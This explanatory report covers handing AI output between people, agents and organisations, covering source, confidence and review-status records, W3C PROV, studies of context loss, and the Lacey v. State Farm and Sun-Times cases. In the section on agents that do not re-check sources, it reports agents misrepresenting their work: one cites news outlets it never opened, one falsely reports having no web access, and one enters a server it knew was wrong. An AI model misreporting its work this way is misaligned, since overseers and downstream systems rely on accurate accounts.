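# Handing AI output from one team or system to the next: source, confidence and review status

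## What a handoff of AI output is and what can be controlled there

A handoff is the moment when an output and responsibility for the next step pass from one person, team or system to another. The sender passes the output on, and the receiver will use it; either may be a person or a program. AI output that is handed off may be a contract summary, a software change, a risk rating or a draft reply to a customer.

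Hospitals define the term in much the same way. *Handoffs, safety culture, and practices*, a study of hospital survey data, uses a definition in which professional responsibility and accountability for some or all of a patient's care move to another person or group, temporarily or permanently. In the definition in *Transition of Care Practices from Emergency Department to Inpatient*, an exchange of information accompanies a transfer of control or responsibility. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, make the same distinction for AI systems. On their account, communication shares information, while a handoff transfers operational responsibility, because the receiving component may execute the output or build its next step on it.

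A message, by contrast, only shares information. If a buyer copies the finance team into an email about a supplier, nobody in finance has to do anything. If the buyer assigns the same email to the security team for clearance, that team must make a decision and answer for it. People turn messages into handoffs without noticing, for instance when a colleague forwards an internal draft to a customer who then acts on it. Age-of-Product's *The AI Definition of Done*, a practitioner's guide for software teams, raises this case against teams that want to exempt internal outputs from any standard.

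### How much AI output changes hands

The clearest counts concern software. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. The figure is self-reported, and Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define "contribution" and that Anthropic warns that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

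A pull request on GitHub, which hosts software projects, is a proposed change that waits for someone to review and merge it, so each one is a handoff. By GitHub's own count, agents opened over 40% of pull requests on the platform in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Tom's Hardware, *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*). Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, puts the number agents opened that September at 110 million.

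An outside count is lower. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analysed work records from more than 700 software companies up to March 2026 and attributed 10.8% of merge requests (another name for pull requests) to AI agents, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. On this count, an agent was the sender in about one code handoff in ten. GitHub's count covers everyone who uses its platform, while Chen and Stratton's covers only the companies in their sample.

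### An invented example: the supplier's certificate

In an invented example, a company wants to buy a payroll service. Its procurement team asks an AI system to read the documents the supplier sent, and the system writes, "The supplier's security certificate is valid until March 2027." Procurement passes the sentence to the security team, which has to decide whether the supplier is safe to use. The security team passes it to a purchase-approval program, which releases the order if the certificate is still valid.

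The sentence is a single claim, meaning one statement within an output that can be true or false on its own. It is short and specific, and a reader has little reason to doubt it. Procurement, however, knows a good deal that no reader could recover from the wording:

- The AI system read three files: a sales brochure, a security questionnaire and a scan of the certificate.
- The date comes from the questionnaire, which the supplier's own staff filled in.
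- The scan is blurred, and the last digit of the expiry year is hard to make out.
- The certificate names one data centre. Procurement has asked the supplier whether the payroll service runs there and is still waiting for a reply.
- Nobody has looked the certificate up with the body that issued it.
- A buyer read the summary before sending it on, but only for spelling and layout.

Procurement is not hiding any of this and would have told the security team if anyone had asked. The unanswered question about the data centre probably matters most. It is a blocker, an unresolved condition that forbids an action until a named party (here the supplier) resolves it. The approval program checks only that the date it receives is in the future, so it releases the order. This can go wrong even if every statement is true, because the certificate may well be valid until March 2027 but cover the wrong building.

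### Source, confidence and review status

A handoff record is the structured information passed along with an output, with three fields. The source field records what produced the claim and from what material, in this case an AI system working from a questionnaire that the supplier completed. The confidence field gives an estimate of how likely the claim is to be correct and the method used to estimate it. The review status field records what has been checked, by whom, against what, when, and on which version. No field can replace another. The certificate would be a better source than the questionnaire, but an AI system can still copy the wrong date from it. High confidence may reflect only how clearly the supplier typed its answer, and "reviewed", without further detail, could mean only that the buyer checked the spelling.

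*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents that alter engineering designs. It divides the work into eight areas of control and specifies what a positive result in each does not establish. For instance, a design tool's report of success does not establish that the intended dimension changed, and the existence of evidence does not establish that it covers every required condition. One test case, run in fluid-flow simulation software, ended with complete evidence and a failing verdict. A receiver who saw only the word "complete" could easily have thought the design was sound. The tests checked a prototype against its own specification, so they show that evidence can be complete when the verdict is a failure, but not how often this happens in working companies.

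The record has to cover each claim separately, because one document can mix well-supported statements with weak ones. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) describes a system that does this when one worker takes over a task from another. The system combines an automatic log with the outgoing worker's written report. For each fact, it tracks which of the two supports it and whether they agree, conflict, or only one supports it. By the same standard, the March 2027 date would count as single-source until someone obtained a legible certificate.

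Published designs for such records differ in what they include. For coding agents, a sample in *Handoff Debt* (2026) lists the changed files, the latest test and its result, the remaining uncertainty and a recommended next action, and it keeps the facts that software recorded apart from the notes that the previous agent wrote. *Beyond Prompt-to-App* (2026), which concerns tools that teachers use to build software, proposes six entries:

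- the professional commitment from which the work started;
- the transformation made to it;
- the model, template, rule or reviewer responsible;
- the evidence behind the resulting status, and its scope;
- the route by which someone can repair or contest the result;
- the consequence for whether the result becomes available to others.

This second list has no separate entry for confidence, and it remains a design proposal that nobody has yet implemented or evaluated.

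### The three settings

Handoffs of AI output happen between people, between AI agents and between organisations. These settings differ mainly in how much the receiver can find out once the output arrives.

In a handoff between people, a worker produces something with an AI system and gives it to a colleague, manager or client. Age-of-Product gives an example of how this can fail. A model turns a team's project board into a Friday status update. The update, which reaches a prospective customer, lists a security feature as in production. The team had dropped the feature three months earlier, but its old title was still on the board, and nobody compared the update with the release notes. A human receiver can call the sender to check, but a fluent, confident update gives them no particular reason to do so.

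An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the outcome and repeats. When one agent hands work to another, the receiver may have only the information the sender put into the handoff. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies this situation in experiments that give the acting agent the handoff but not the full policy record behind it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count free-form text between agents as a risk factor in its own right, because neither agent can reliably tell what the other knows or needs. They add that developers do not generally train models to question a user's authority when they receive an instruction. An agent therefore can't be relied on to question a handoff unless its designers have told it when to stop and ask.

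When output passes between organisations, the receiver can no longer see anything on the sender's side. Reid and colleagues note that each organisation's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary, and that once data or a commitment has crossed it, the sender cannot reverse the step alone. Agreeing on a common form solves only part of the problem, because a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things on each side. In the certificate example, the supplier might use "valid" to mean that the certificate has not expired, while the buyer takes it to mean that the certificate also covers the service on offer. Within a single company, management can require a record and define its terms, but separate organisations have to negotiate both. Wang and colleagues limit their framework to single companies and do not address how responsibility is divided between them.

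Real workflows mix these settings. The supplier's documents cross an organisational boundary before the AI system reads them, procurement and the security team are groups of people, and the last receiver is a program. A company may also misjudge which setting it is in. Reid and colleagues caution that a supplier or customer who appears to be a person may be using an agent.

### Why the handoff is a good place for a check

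A control point is a place in a workflow where someone can stop the work, check it or send it back before it goes on. The gate is the check at that point. A person or a program reads the handoff record and decides whether to accept the output, check it further, return it or hold it.

Reid and colleagues illustrate a simple gate with a travel-booking assistant. An employee asks a chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a separate booking agent. If the chatbot sends an ordinary sentence, the booking agent fills the gaps with assumptions that are usually right, but in this case it buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to complete a form, the fields for departure airport and cabin class are left empty, and the booking agent stops and asks for them. This is an illustration, not an experiment, and they concede that the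 version without a form may look badly designed. It does show why the form helps, since a program can detect an empty field more directly than a detail missing from a sentence.

Such a check could sit anywhere in a workflow, but the handoff suits it partly because the sender still has the information the receiver will need. Procurement has the three files open and remembers the unanswered email. A month later, someone on the security team would have to reconstruct all of it, which *Handoff Debt* calls a rediscovery cost.

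Responsibility also passes to the receiver at this point, which gives them a reason to ask questions and a chance to refuse. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes rules for people and agents who share tasks. Under these rules, the outgoing operator proposes a handoff at the end of a shift, listing the current status, the next action and any blockers. After the receiver accepts it, the coordinating software reassigns the tasks. If a gate worked in the same order, the sender would keep the work until the receiver accepted it.

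Finally, work has often already paused at a handoff, with a report sitting in an inbox or a pull request in a queue, so a check there need not interrupt anything. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports, from Anthropic's own data, that the company's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. However, Chen and Stratton found that the average time from submitting a code change to merging it rose by 49% after companies introduced agents. This suggests that reviewers are already the scarce resource and that requiring a person at every handoff would lengthen the queue. Work passed between two agents may also not pause at all unless a designer adds a pause. Both points favour gates that a program can operate from the record, with people reviewing only the doubtful cases.

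A gate can establish that a record is complete, that a blocker is still open or that a named person carried out a check, but the underlying claim may still be false, and the receiver still has to do its own work. In Wang and colleagues' proposed design, an agent that hands over a new component includes the version, the actual change and any unresolved observations. Even if the sender reports that the job is finished, the receiving agent must confirm that the request concerns that version and that its own inputs derive from it. In the certificate case, the same rule would require the purchase-approval program to hold the order while the question about the data centre remains open, even though the date is in the future and two teams have already passed it along.

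## How context is lost at handoffs and why that raises risk

The purchase-approval program can hold the payroll order only if it receives word that the question about the data centre is still open. Procurement might leave the question out of its message (omission), or mention it in a long email that a colleague then shortens to one line (compression). That line might go into a weekly digest and the digest into a monthly one, so that people end up summarising summaries. Or procurement might never have noticed that the certificate names only one building, and so have nothing to pass on. Rewording can also soften a blocker into advice or change what a claim asserts.

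### Why the receiver cannot recover the loss

A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what a receiver can do about any of this. In plain words, a receiver who sees only the text cannot recover what the text no longer holds. Write K for what the sender knew, T for the text that crosses, and R for whatever the receiver concludes. The quantity I(K; T), called mutual information, measures how much the text reduces uncertainty about what the sender knew. If R depends on K only through T, then

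I(K; R) ≤ I(K; T).

Rereading the text, or giving it to a better analyst or a stronger model, changes how the receiver gets from T to R but doesn't change the right-hand side.

Suppose the AI system would have written "valid until March 2027" whether it had read the date from a sharp scan or from the supplier's questionnaire. The security team can't tell from the sentence which source the system used. Even if the team knows from experience that questionnaires often contain errors, it can only distrust every such sentence equally.

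The limit applies only while the text is the receiver's only source of the facts. An analyst who phones procurement or opens the scan gets new information, though this takes some time. The harm from a lost detail therefore depends on how much is missing from the text and on whether receivers check another source when they have one. Researchers have studied both in AI agents, whose messages are easy to log and compare with the information each agent had.

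### Details that never get written down

Omissions are hard to measure because someone has to know what the sender had and did not pass on. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) establishes this for one detail. The benchmark tests whether language models can build AI agents for business tasks, such as reviewing documents for policy violations. In the paper's own test harness (the software that runs a model and gives it tools), an orchestrating agent interviews a simulated customer and then delegates the programming to a coding agent. The coding agent sees only what the orchestrator writes to it, and each request starts a new conversation.

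The detail was the field name "file_data". Documents reach the finished software in this field, and software that reads from anywhere else never receives them. The orchestrator's own instructions always contain the name. Srivastava and colleagues audited 292 builds by seven models and counted a handoff loss when the finished code never used the name and no message to a coding agent had contained it.

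Such losses occurred in 29 builds, or 9.9% of the total. Only three of the seven tasks involve attachments, and the rate among those was 23% (29 of 126 builds). Most of the losses were in compliance review, where they affected 24 of 42 builds. On a scale from 0 to 1, compliance builds with the loss averaged 0.18, and those without it averaged 0.44.

In one of the failed builds, the orchestrator wrote that the document text was whatever came in the input. A human reader might well have accepted that as an instruction. The coding agent guessed three field names, all wrong, and the software it wrote never received the contracts it was supposed to review.

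The missing name accounts for only part of the gap between 0.18 and 0.44. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it in 18 attachment builds each, while GPT-OSS-120B, one of the weakest models in the study, lost it in 8 of 18, and weaker models also write worse software for other reasons. The count of 29 is a lower bound, because the audit classed a name that arrived after the code was written as a programming error and could not measure the loss of less literal context, such as the customer's answers or the rules of the business.

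Three of the models also worked in their vendors' own harnesses, where a single agent reads the specification file and writes the code, and none of them failed to read the attachments there. Srivastava and colleagues now plan to give the coding agent the specification as a file. Passing along the original instead of a paraphrase also suits any other detail that has to arrive exactly, such as a date, a version number or the name of a building.

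A sender can also omit a condition. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated sales case in which a coordinating agent asked a legal agent about a special discount. The legal agent replied that it had approved the offer with conditions, including a 12-month limit on price protection and a 7% cap on renewal increases. The coordinator never passed this decision to the agent that kept the customer records, and the final record lacked both the terms and the evidence for them.

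Omitting information at a handoff is dangerous because the omission can look like a finding. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied a system that diagnoses computer faults by splitting the investigation among worker agents. In one campaign, 98 of 554 workers handed on nothing, and the next stage treated the missing output as "nothing found". In Shekkizhar and colleagues' legal scenarios, a lead agent stated in its finished memo that nobody had provided an expert's report, but another agent on its team held the report and the lead had never asked for it. A handoff record therefore needs separate entries for "looked and found nothing" and "did not look", since a blank could mean either.

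### Text cut to fit a limit

Information can be compressed without any judgement about what matters. In Sehgal and colleagues' system, the harness cut long results from the agent's tools at a fixed number of characters before passing them to the model. Across 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, and every cut result became malformed data. The largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the space available to the model, so there was plenty of room for the full text.

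The cut removed whatever came last in the results. In the affected results, one list of running programs reached the model in 99.3% of calls, while a second list, later in the same text and no less important, reached it in 4.7%. A page limit similarly removes caveats that an author puts at the end of a report.

The agent's accuracy followed the same pattern. It diagnosed between 40 and 55 of 60 faults when the evidence was in the list that survived, and between 0 and 24 of 60 when it was in the other list. To test whether the cut was responsible, Sehgal and colleagues repaired the system and then reintroduced only the cut. The agent still named the faulty program in 15 of 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 in the repaired version, but it needed 28% more tool calls. It needed 43% more when the researchers reversed the order of the text so that the cut removed the faulty program's own list.

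The agent could manage without the list because the faulty program was the busiest one in the log and also appeared in other tables. In a larger log from a real deployment, the faulty program did not stand out. The repaired system identified it in 3 of 6 runs, and the system with the cut did so in 0 of 5. These samples are very small, and Sehgal and colleagues leave open whether the cut explains the original gap in accuracy. The pattern is still what one would expect from the inequality. A receiver that has another way to find the answer must do extra work, while a receiver without one is more likely to get the answer wrong.

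### Summaries of summaries, and what the sender had not understood

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separated the effect of shortening a text once from that of shortening it repeatedly. The study used 56 small text games with hidden rules, and an agent could earn up to five marks in each attempt. The rules of every game fit into a 300-character note. A reference model reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts when it had such a note from the game's designer, and in 0.6% when it had none. A poor result therefore meant that the agent did not know the rules, and anyone could compare its notes with the correct ones.

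Liu compared four arrangements, each lasting eight lives of one game:

- One agent played all eight lives and kept its whole history.
- Eight agents played one life each and received the full record of earlier lives.
- Eight agents played one life each and received a 300-character note, whose writer could consult the full record.
- Eight agents played one life each and received a 300-character note, whose writer had only the previous note and its own life to go on.

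In the last arrangement, every note after the first is a summary of a summary. All six models in the study learned less this way than as a single agent with its full history. By the end, a chain of eight agents had reached the level a single agent reached after 2.5 to 4.1 lives, depending on the model.

To find where the loss occurred, Liu ran all four arrangements with three of the models, each on the ten games in which it had lost most. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 4.24 marks on its ten games as a single agent and 1.65 in the chain of summaries, a loss of 2.59. When the writer could read the full record but had the same 300-character limit, the model averaged 3.47. Access to the full record recovered 1.82 marks, or 70% of the loss. The table breaks down the loss for all three models.

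| Model | Loss from changing agents | Loss from one compression | Loss from repeated compression | Repeated compression as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 40% |

Changing agents reduced performance little or not at all, and for GPT-6 Astra the fresh agents did slightly better than the one that had played throughout. Repeated compression caused the largest part of the loss for the two stronger models. For GPT-5.6 Terra, a single compression caused slightly more of the loss than repeated compression did, probably because that model is also worse at summarising a full record.

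The notes suggest that this happens because the chain was good at carrying conclusions forward but poor at reaching new ones. When a note by GPT-6.1 Sol stated a rule correctly, the next note kept it 89% of the time, but when a rule was missing, the next note supplied it only 14% of the time. The chain lost only 0.03 marks in games that this model could work out within two lives, compared with 1.01 in games that took it more than four lives or that it never solved. A rule that takes several lives to see starts as scattered observations. The writer doesn't know that they matter and leaves them out, so the next agent can't combine them with its own.

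A good form may not solve this problem. Liu asked some writers to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, what they had ruled out and what was still open, which is close to what a handoff record asks for. On the ten games in which it had lost most, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.57 with the ledger and 1.65 with a plain request. A longer note of 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83. Liu thinks the extra room lets the writer include raw observations as well as conclusions. A form can only prompt senders to write down what they already know, so the receiver needs the underlying material to find what the sender has not worked out. For example, if procurement attaches the scan, someone on the security team may spot the name of a data centre that procurement missed.

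The percentages probably exaggerate the loss, because Liu chose the ten games for each model where it was largest. Over all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.64 marks, and access to the full record recovered 0.39 marks. The games are artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses of this size occur in software development or other real work. The advice to write each new summary from the original record, not from the last summary, is safer to apply to such work.

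### Receivers who do not go back to the source

A lost detail would matter less if receivers regularly looked it up again. Shekkizhar and colleagues, most of them at Salesforce, examined this in more than 2,500 recorded runs of agents working with other agents, across 488 scenarios in areas such as legal work, customer records, security incidents and contract negotiation. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation, had its own private documents and tools, and could reach the others only by message. The researchers compared the agents' messages with logs of what they had done.

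They found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim by fetching a document or querying a source again, though agents did sometimes repeat a calculation. In one run, a coordinating agent filed an answer that happened to be right. It based the answer on what it called four separate news outlets without contradictions, but it had opened none of them and relied on quotations that other agents had sent.

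In another run, the only agent with access to the web reported that it had none. Its built-in browsing tool had refused two requests, and it never tried the command line. The team failed the task. A different agent in the same position used the command line and found the answer at once. According to Shekkizhar and colleagues, a mistaken report of this kind can lead a whole team to stop trying.

Agents noticed when a claim conflicted with records they already held, but that did not always stop them from passing on the error. In a simulated security incident, an analyst agent saw that the lead agent had isolated the wrong server and objected. The lead refused to change course. The analyst named the right server in the text of its final report but entered the wrong one in the field for the isolated host, so a program that read only that field would have acted on the error.

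Factual checks took place where the scenario's rules required them, such as an automatic comparison that failed a build when two sets of figures differed. Some agents also helped their recipients unprompted. One began its reply by saying it had only one email and listing the reports it lacked, so the lead agent knew where to look next.

The study may have missed some failures because software did much of the tagging of the transcripts, with people checking the most important tags. Each model ran mainly in its own vendor's harness, so the effects of the model and the harness can't be fully separated. Shekkizhar and colleagues claim only to show which failures occur, not how often, and the scenarios were built for research. Even so, a designer would be unwise to assume that an agent will check a claim just because it can. An error that the first receiver misses may also be harder to spot later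 in the chain.

### What one missing field costs

People rarely check everything they receive, and without a record they can't tell where checking would help most. Suppose an AI system hands over 100 claims. Half come from clear documents and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. The other half come from poor scans and guesswork, and each has a 40% chance of being wrong. The receiver has time to check 50 claims and catches every error in those 50.

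The strong half contains 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 expected errors and the weak half 50 × 0.40 = 20, which makes 20.5 in all. If all 100 claims look alike, the receiver can only pick 50 at random, which on average catches half the errors and leaves 10.25. If each claim arrives with its confidence, the receiver checks the weak half and leaves 0.5. Losing the confidence field therefore leaves 9.75 more errors after the same number of checks. To get down to 0.5 by random checking, the receiver would have to check about 98 of the 100 claims.

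| What the receiver checks | Expected errors left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5 |
| 50 claims at random | 10.25 |
| The 50 weak claims | 0.5 |
| The 50 strong claims | 20 |

The last row describes a receiver whose confidence labels are reversed. It does worse than a receiver with no labels, so a misleading field can be more harmful than a missing one. Labels can still help when some are wrong. If the sender put ten claims from each half into the wrong group, checking the group labelled weak would still leave only 4.4 errors. Labels give no advantage if every claim is equally likely to be wrong, because then the order of checking makes no difference.

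The example is deliberately simple. In practice, checks miss some errors, some claims take longer to check than others, and one error may do far more harm than another. The arithmetic also doesn't show that senders can estimate their confidence well enough to be useful.

### Lacey v. State Farm: an outline passed between law firms

*Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025) was an insurance case in a California federal court. The court file contains both a sanctions order and the lawyers' sworn declarations, so it shows unusually clearly what each side of a handoff knew. In April 2025, the plaintiff's two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, had to file a short brief with the special master, a retired judge the court had appointed to settle a dispute over confidential documents.

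An attorney at Ellis George used AI tools to produce an outline with case citations and emailed it to two lawyers at K&L Gates. He knew that AI had supplied the legal research and that he had not verified it, but he didn't tell them either fact. According to his firm, he did say that the outline was "not intended to be a guide". He was referring to the arguments, though, and did not warn them that some of the cases might not exist.

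Each side thought checking was the other's job. The attorney assumed whoever drafted the brief would check the citations. The K&L Gates associate who drafted it had once worked at Ellis George, knew its standards and believed the citations had already been checked. He verified the cases he had found himself in Westlaw, a legal database, but not those from the outline, which is like checking only the strong half of the 100 claims. Ellis George then took over the final version, and a K&L Gates partner assumed the firm would check the citations thoroughly at that stage.

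About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two referred to cases that do not exist. The special master wrote that the brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he looked up the decisions, and that the false material had almost ended up in a judicial order. When he queried two citations, the lawyers removed them and sent a revised brief that still contained about half a dozen AI errors. The covering email said the citations had been "addressed and updated". The associate had confirmed only the replacements for the two queried citations, but a reader could easily have taken the phrase to cover the whole brief.

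The special master struck the briefs, denied the plaintiff's requests in the document dispute and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He faulted the attorney for sending the material without disclosing its origin and K&L Gates for not checking it.

Review status is the field most likely to have stopped the error. An entry such as "case citations not checked" would have contradicted what the associate believed, and he had the database he needed to check them. The source field might also have worked. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI tools without specific training, so a note that AI had supplied the research would probably have prompted questions. According to the C.D. Cal. file, the attorney later acknowledged that he should have told the drafter about the AI to make sure someone checked the citations.

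### The summer reading list in the Chicago Sun-Times

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books. NPR (2025) reported that only five of them exist. The list attributed the invented books to real authors such as Isabel Allende and Percival Everett. It was part of "Heat Index", a supplement that *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also carried.

A freelance writer put the supplement together for King Features, a syndicate that sells ready-made content to newspapers, and King Features licensed it to the papers. The writer knew that he had used AI for his research and, as he told reporters, that he had not double-checked its output (Fortune, 2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that he did not tell the syndicate about the AI. He had assembled the package in February, roughly three months before it appeared in print.

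Even less information reached the newspapers. The list had no byline, and the section's cover carried only the *Sun-Times* name, although papers usually mark licensed material, as Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) pointed out. A marketing executive at Chicago Public Media, which owns the paper, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that nobody there had reviewed the section and that the company historically had not reviewed the inserts it bought.

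A source field that truthfully disclosed the use of AI would have stopped the list at the syndicate, King Features. The company said in a statement, quoted in Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*, that it had a strict policy against using AI to create content. But the policy also gave a freelancer a reason to leave the field blank, so a field that relies on the sender's honesty would have been weak protection here.

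Review status looks more promising, provided that the record has to state who checked the titles, against what and when. The writer could not have filled that in truthfully without looking the books up, and searching a library catalogue for 15 titles doesn't take long. The newspaper could also have refused any insert that arrived with the entry empty, even if nobody in Chicago suspected AI.

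## Recording the source of an output

"Source" can mean at least four things: the system that produced the output, the instructions it received, the material it worked from, and the evidence for each claim. A record that doesn't separate them can easily leave out the one the receiver needs. For example, if the summer reading list had reached King Features marked "AI-generated", an editor would have known to be careful, but not which of the 15 titles to look up.

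### Four things called "source"

The producing system is the model that wrote the output, along with its version and settings. One common setting is temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. The version needs its own entry because, as *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) points out, it can change independently of the workflow that uses the model. Procurement could follow the same procedure in May and June and get answers from two different versions of the model.

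A receiver who can read the instructions given to the system can tell whether it looked for an answer and didn't find one, or nobody asked the question. For example, if the buyer typed only "When does the certificate expire?", that would explain why the summary doesn't mention the data centre.

The material is everything the system was given, in this case the brochure, the questionnaire and the scan. Listing it also shows what was missing, such as the register of the body that issued the certificate.

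The evidence for a claim is the particular passage that supports it. For the March 2027 date, that is one answer in the questionnaire. People can easily mistake material for evidence, because a list of three files looks like support for everything in the summary. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing the behaviour of AI agents, separates the evidence that supports a conclusion from whatever influenced it. Its example is a false item in an agent's memory, which can cause an action but supports nothing. Similarly, a confident sales brochure might lead an AI system to write "valid" even if the brochure contains no information about the certificate.

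Lineage links four steps in order: the supplier's staff filled in the questionnaire, procurement gave it to the AI system with an instruction, the system wrote the sentence, and a buyer corrected the spelling before sending it on. The order matters because a check made before an edit doesn't cover the edited text.

### The W3C model of entities, activities and agents

A standard vocabulary for lineage has existed since 2013. It is called PROV, and it comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the history of a thing with three basic types:

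- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a chart or an idea.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or running software, so the term is much wider than "AI agent".

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives an example of how a provenance record can help trace an error. Betty, a blogger, sees what looks like an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. The record shows that Derek, acting on behalf of a chart company, used a government dataset and a list of regions to group the figures by region, then drew the chart from the grouped figures. Betty now knows where the error could have entered and whom to ask.

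The same vocabulary fits the certificate claim:

| What happened | How PROV describes it |
|---|---|
| The supplier's staff filled in the questionnaire for their employer | Attribution to the staff, who acted on behalf of the supplier |
| The AI system read the brochure, the questionnaire and the scan | Usage of three entities |
| The AI system wrote the sentence | Generation of a new entity |
| The date came from the questionnaire | Derivation |
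| The system followed the buyer's instructions | Association of the system with the activity, under a plan |
| The buyer corrected the spelling | Revision, which produces a second version |

The difference between usage and derivation matters most to the security team. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a colour that never reaches the canvas, so the activity used the paint but the painting does not derive from it. In the certificate case, the system used three files but took the date from only one. A log of opened files would list the scan of the certificate, so a reader might well conclude that the date came from the certificate itself.

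A PROV record can also be wrong, because it contains provenance "as asserted", according to the documentation for prov, a software library for writing such records. W3C therefore allows a set of provenance statements to have its own provenance record of who made the statements and when. The security team would want this second record if the AI system had described its own sources.

### What PROV does not record

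PROV cannot express that a passage supports a claim. Wang, Zhang and colleagues define nine relations that a record of an agent's work might need, and find that two of them, "supports" and "contradicts", have no counterpart in PROV. PROV records how something was produced, whereas judging support means comparing what two texts say. If the AI system had misread the expiry year in the questionnaire, the record "derived from the questionnaire" would still be true. An organisation that adopts PROV therefore has to add its own link between a claim and the passage that supports it.

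Software can't simply log that link. Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish entries by how they came to exist:

- The software running an agent can record which files the agent opened, and anyone can confirm this from the log.
- A person or a model can judge afterwards whether a passage supports a claim.
- The agent can declare its own sources, for instance by adding a citation.

Declared entries are considered the weakest because a citation may not support the sentence it follows. The same caution applies to a model's written reasoning, since a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on one it never mentions.

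Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore advise anyone who has to audit an agent to keep an ordinary log of each step and spend the rest of the budget on replaying runs and on people who judge, by an agreed standard, whether the evidence supports the claim. A more detailed log would cost more and still not show whether it does. This advice rests on their definitions, and they did not test it in a working audit. For a handoff record, the advice suggests at least marking whether software logged an entry, a person judged it or the AI system supplied it.

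### One record for the document or one for each claim

A single record for a whole document takes little effort, because software can fill in the model, the instructions and the list of files, but the receiver can learn very little from it. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) considers the statements that authors now attach to manuscripts to say they used AI. These statements are often true, but they don't show whether the AI checked grammar or shaped the argument, or whether anyone verified the sources. The paper suggests describing AI's part separately for documents, chapters, sections and paragraphs, and notes that PROV has no categories for distinguishing a spelling correction from newly generated content. It is a position paper whose worked example is the article itself, so it doesn't show that readers make better decisions with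 the extra detail.

A record for each claim keeps weak statements apart from strong ones, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that more detailed records need more storage and annotation work, make systems more complex and expose more private information. Exposure is a particular concern when output leaves an organisation, because a link to the exact passage may reveal a document that the sender can't share.

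One way to limit the cost is to put the detail where errors would do most harm. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *ARISMA*, take this approach in guidelines for literature reviews that use AI. They divide the facts that a review extracts from each study into three classes:

- For descriptive facts, such as the country of a study, an AI system may fill in the form and a person checks it quickly.
- For interpretive facts, such as a theme, the system may make suggestions, but people decide.
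- For critical figures, such as sample sizes and effect estimates, a person confirms each value against the page it came from.

Moghaddam and Alipour also exclude from the finished review any sentence that nobody can trace to a verified entry or a recorded decision. They consulted 21 researchers and information specialists while drafting the guidelines, but they do not report a trial of the full method. They support taking more care over figures by citing an evaluation of data extraction from clinical trials, in which accuracy for values such as means and standard deviations fell as low as 24% to 56%, depending on the model and the variable.

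Linking only the claims that a decision depends on can take much less time than linking them all. Suppose procurement's summary contains 60 claims and linking each one to its source passage takes two minutes. Linking all 60 would take two hours, but linking only the six that the purchase depends on would take 12 minutes. The entries for the model, the instructions and the files would be recorded once and apply to all 60. The receiver should probably choose the six, because procurement might not realise that the data centre is decisive, whereas the security team would know to ask which building the certificate covers.

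### Nine questions and who needs the answers

Egami and Hamasaki (2026), in *A Prompt-Aware Structuring Framework for Reliable Reuse of AI-Generated Content*, started the design of their record by listing nine questions it should answer. Their software attaches the answers to an output when a model produces it. The table applies their questions to the certificate summary and shows what the security team could do with each answer before accepting the work.

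| Question | Use at the handoff |
|---|---|
| Which prompts led to the output? | Shows what nobody asked the system to look for |
| Who wrote the prompts? | Little, unless the team needs to ask about them |
| Which model or agent produced it? | Refuse it if the company has not approved that model |
| Which settings did the model use? | None in most cases |
| How confident was the model? | Decide what to check first, if the figure is reliable |
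| When did the model produce it? | Ask for a new summary if the documents have changed since |
| Who modified it? | Ask that person what they changed |
| What reasoning did the model give? | Little, since it may not show how the model reached the answer |
| What is the digital signature? | Let a program detect later changes |

This sorting is a matter of judgement, and another receiver might sort the answers differently. For example, a team that tests AI systems would care a lot about settings.

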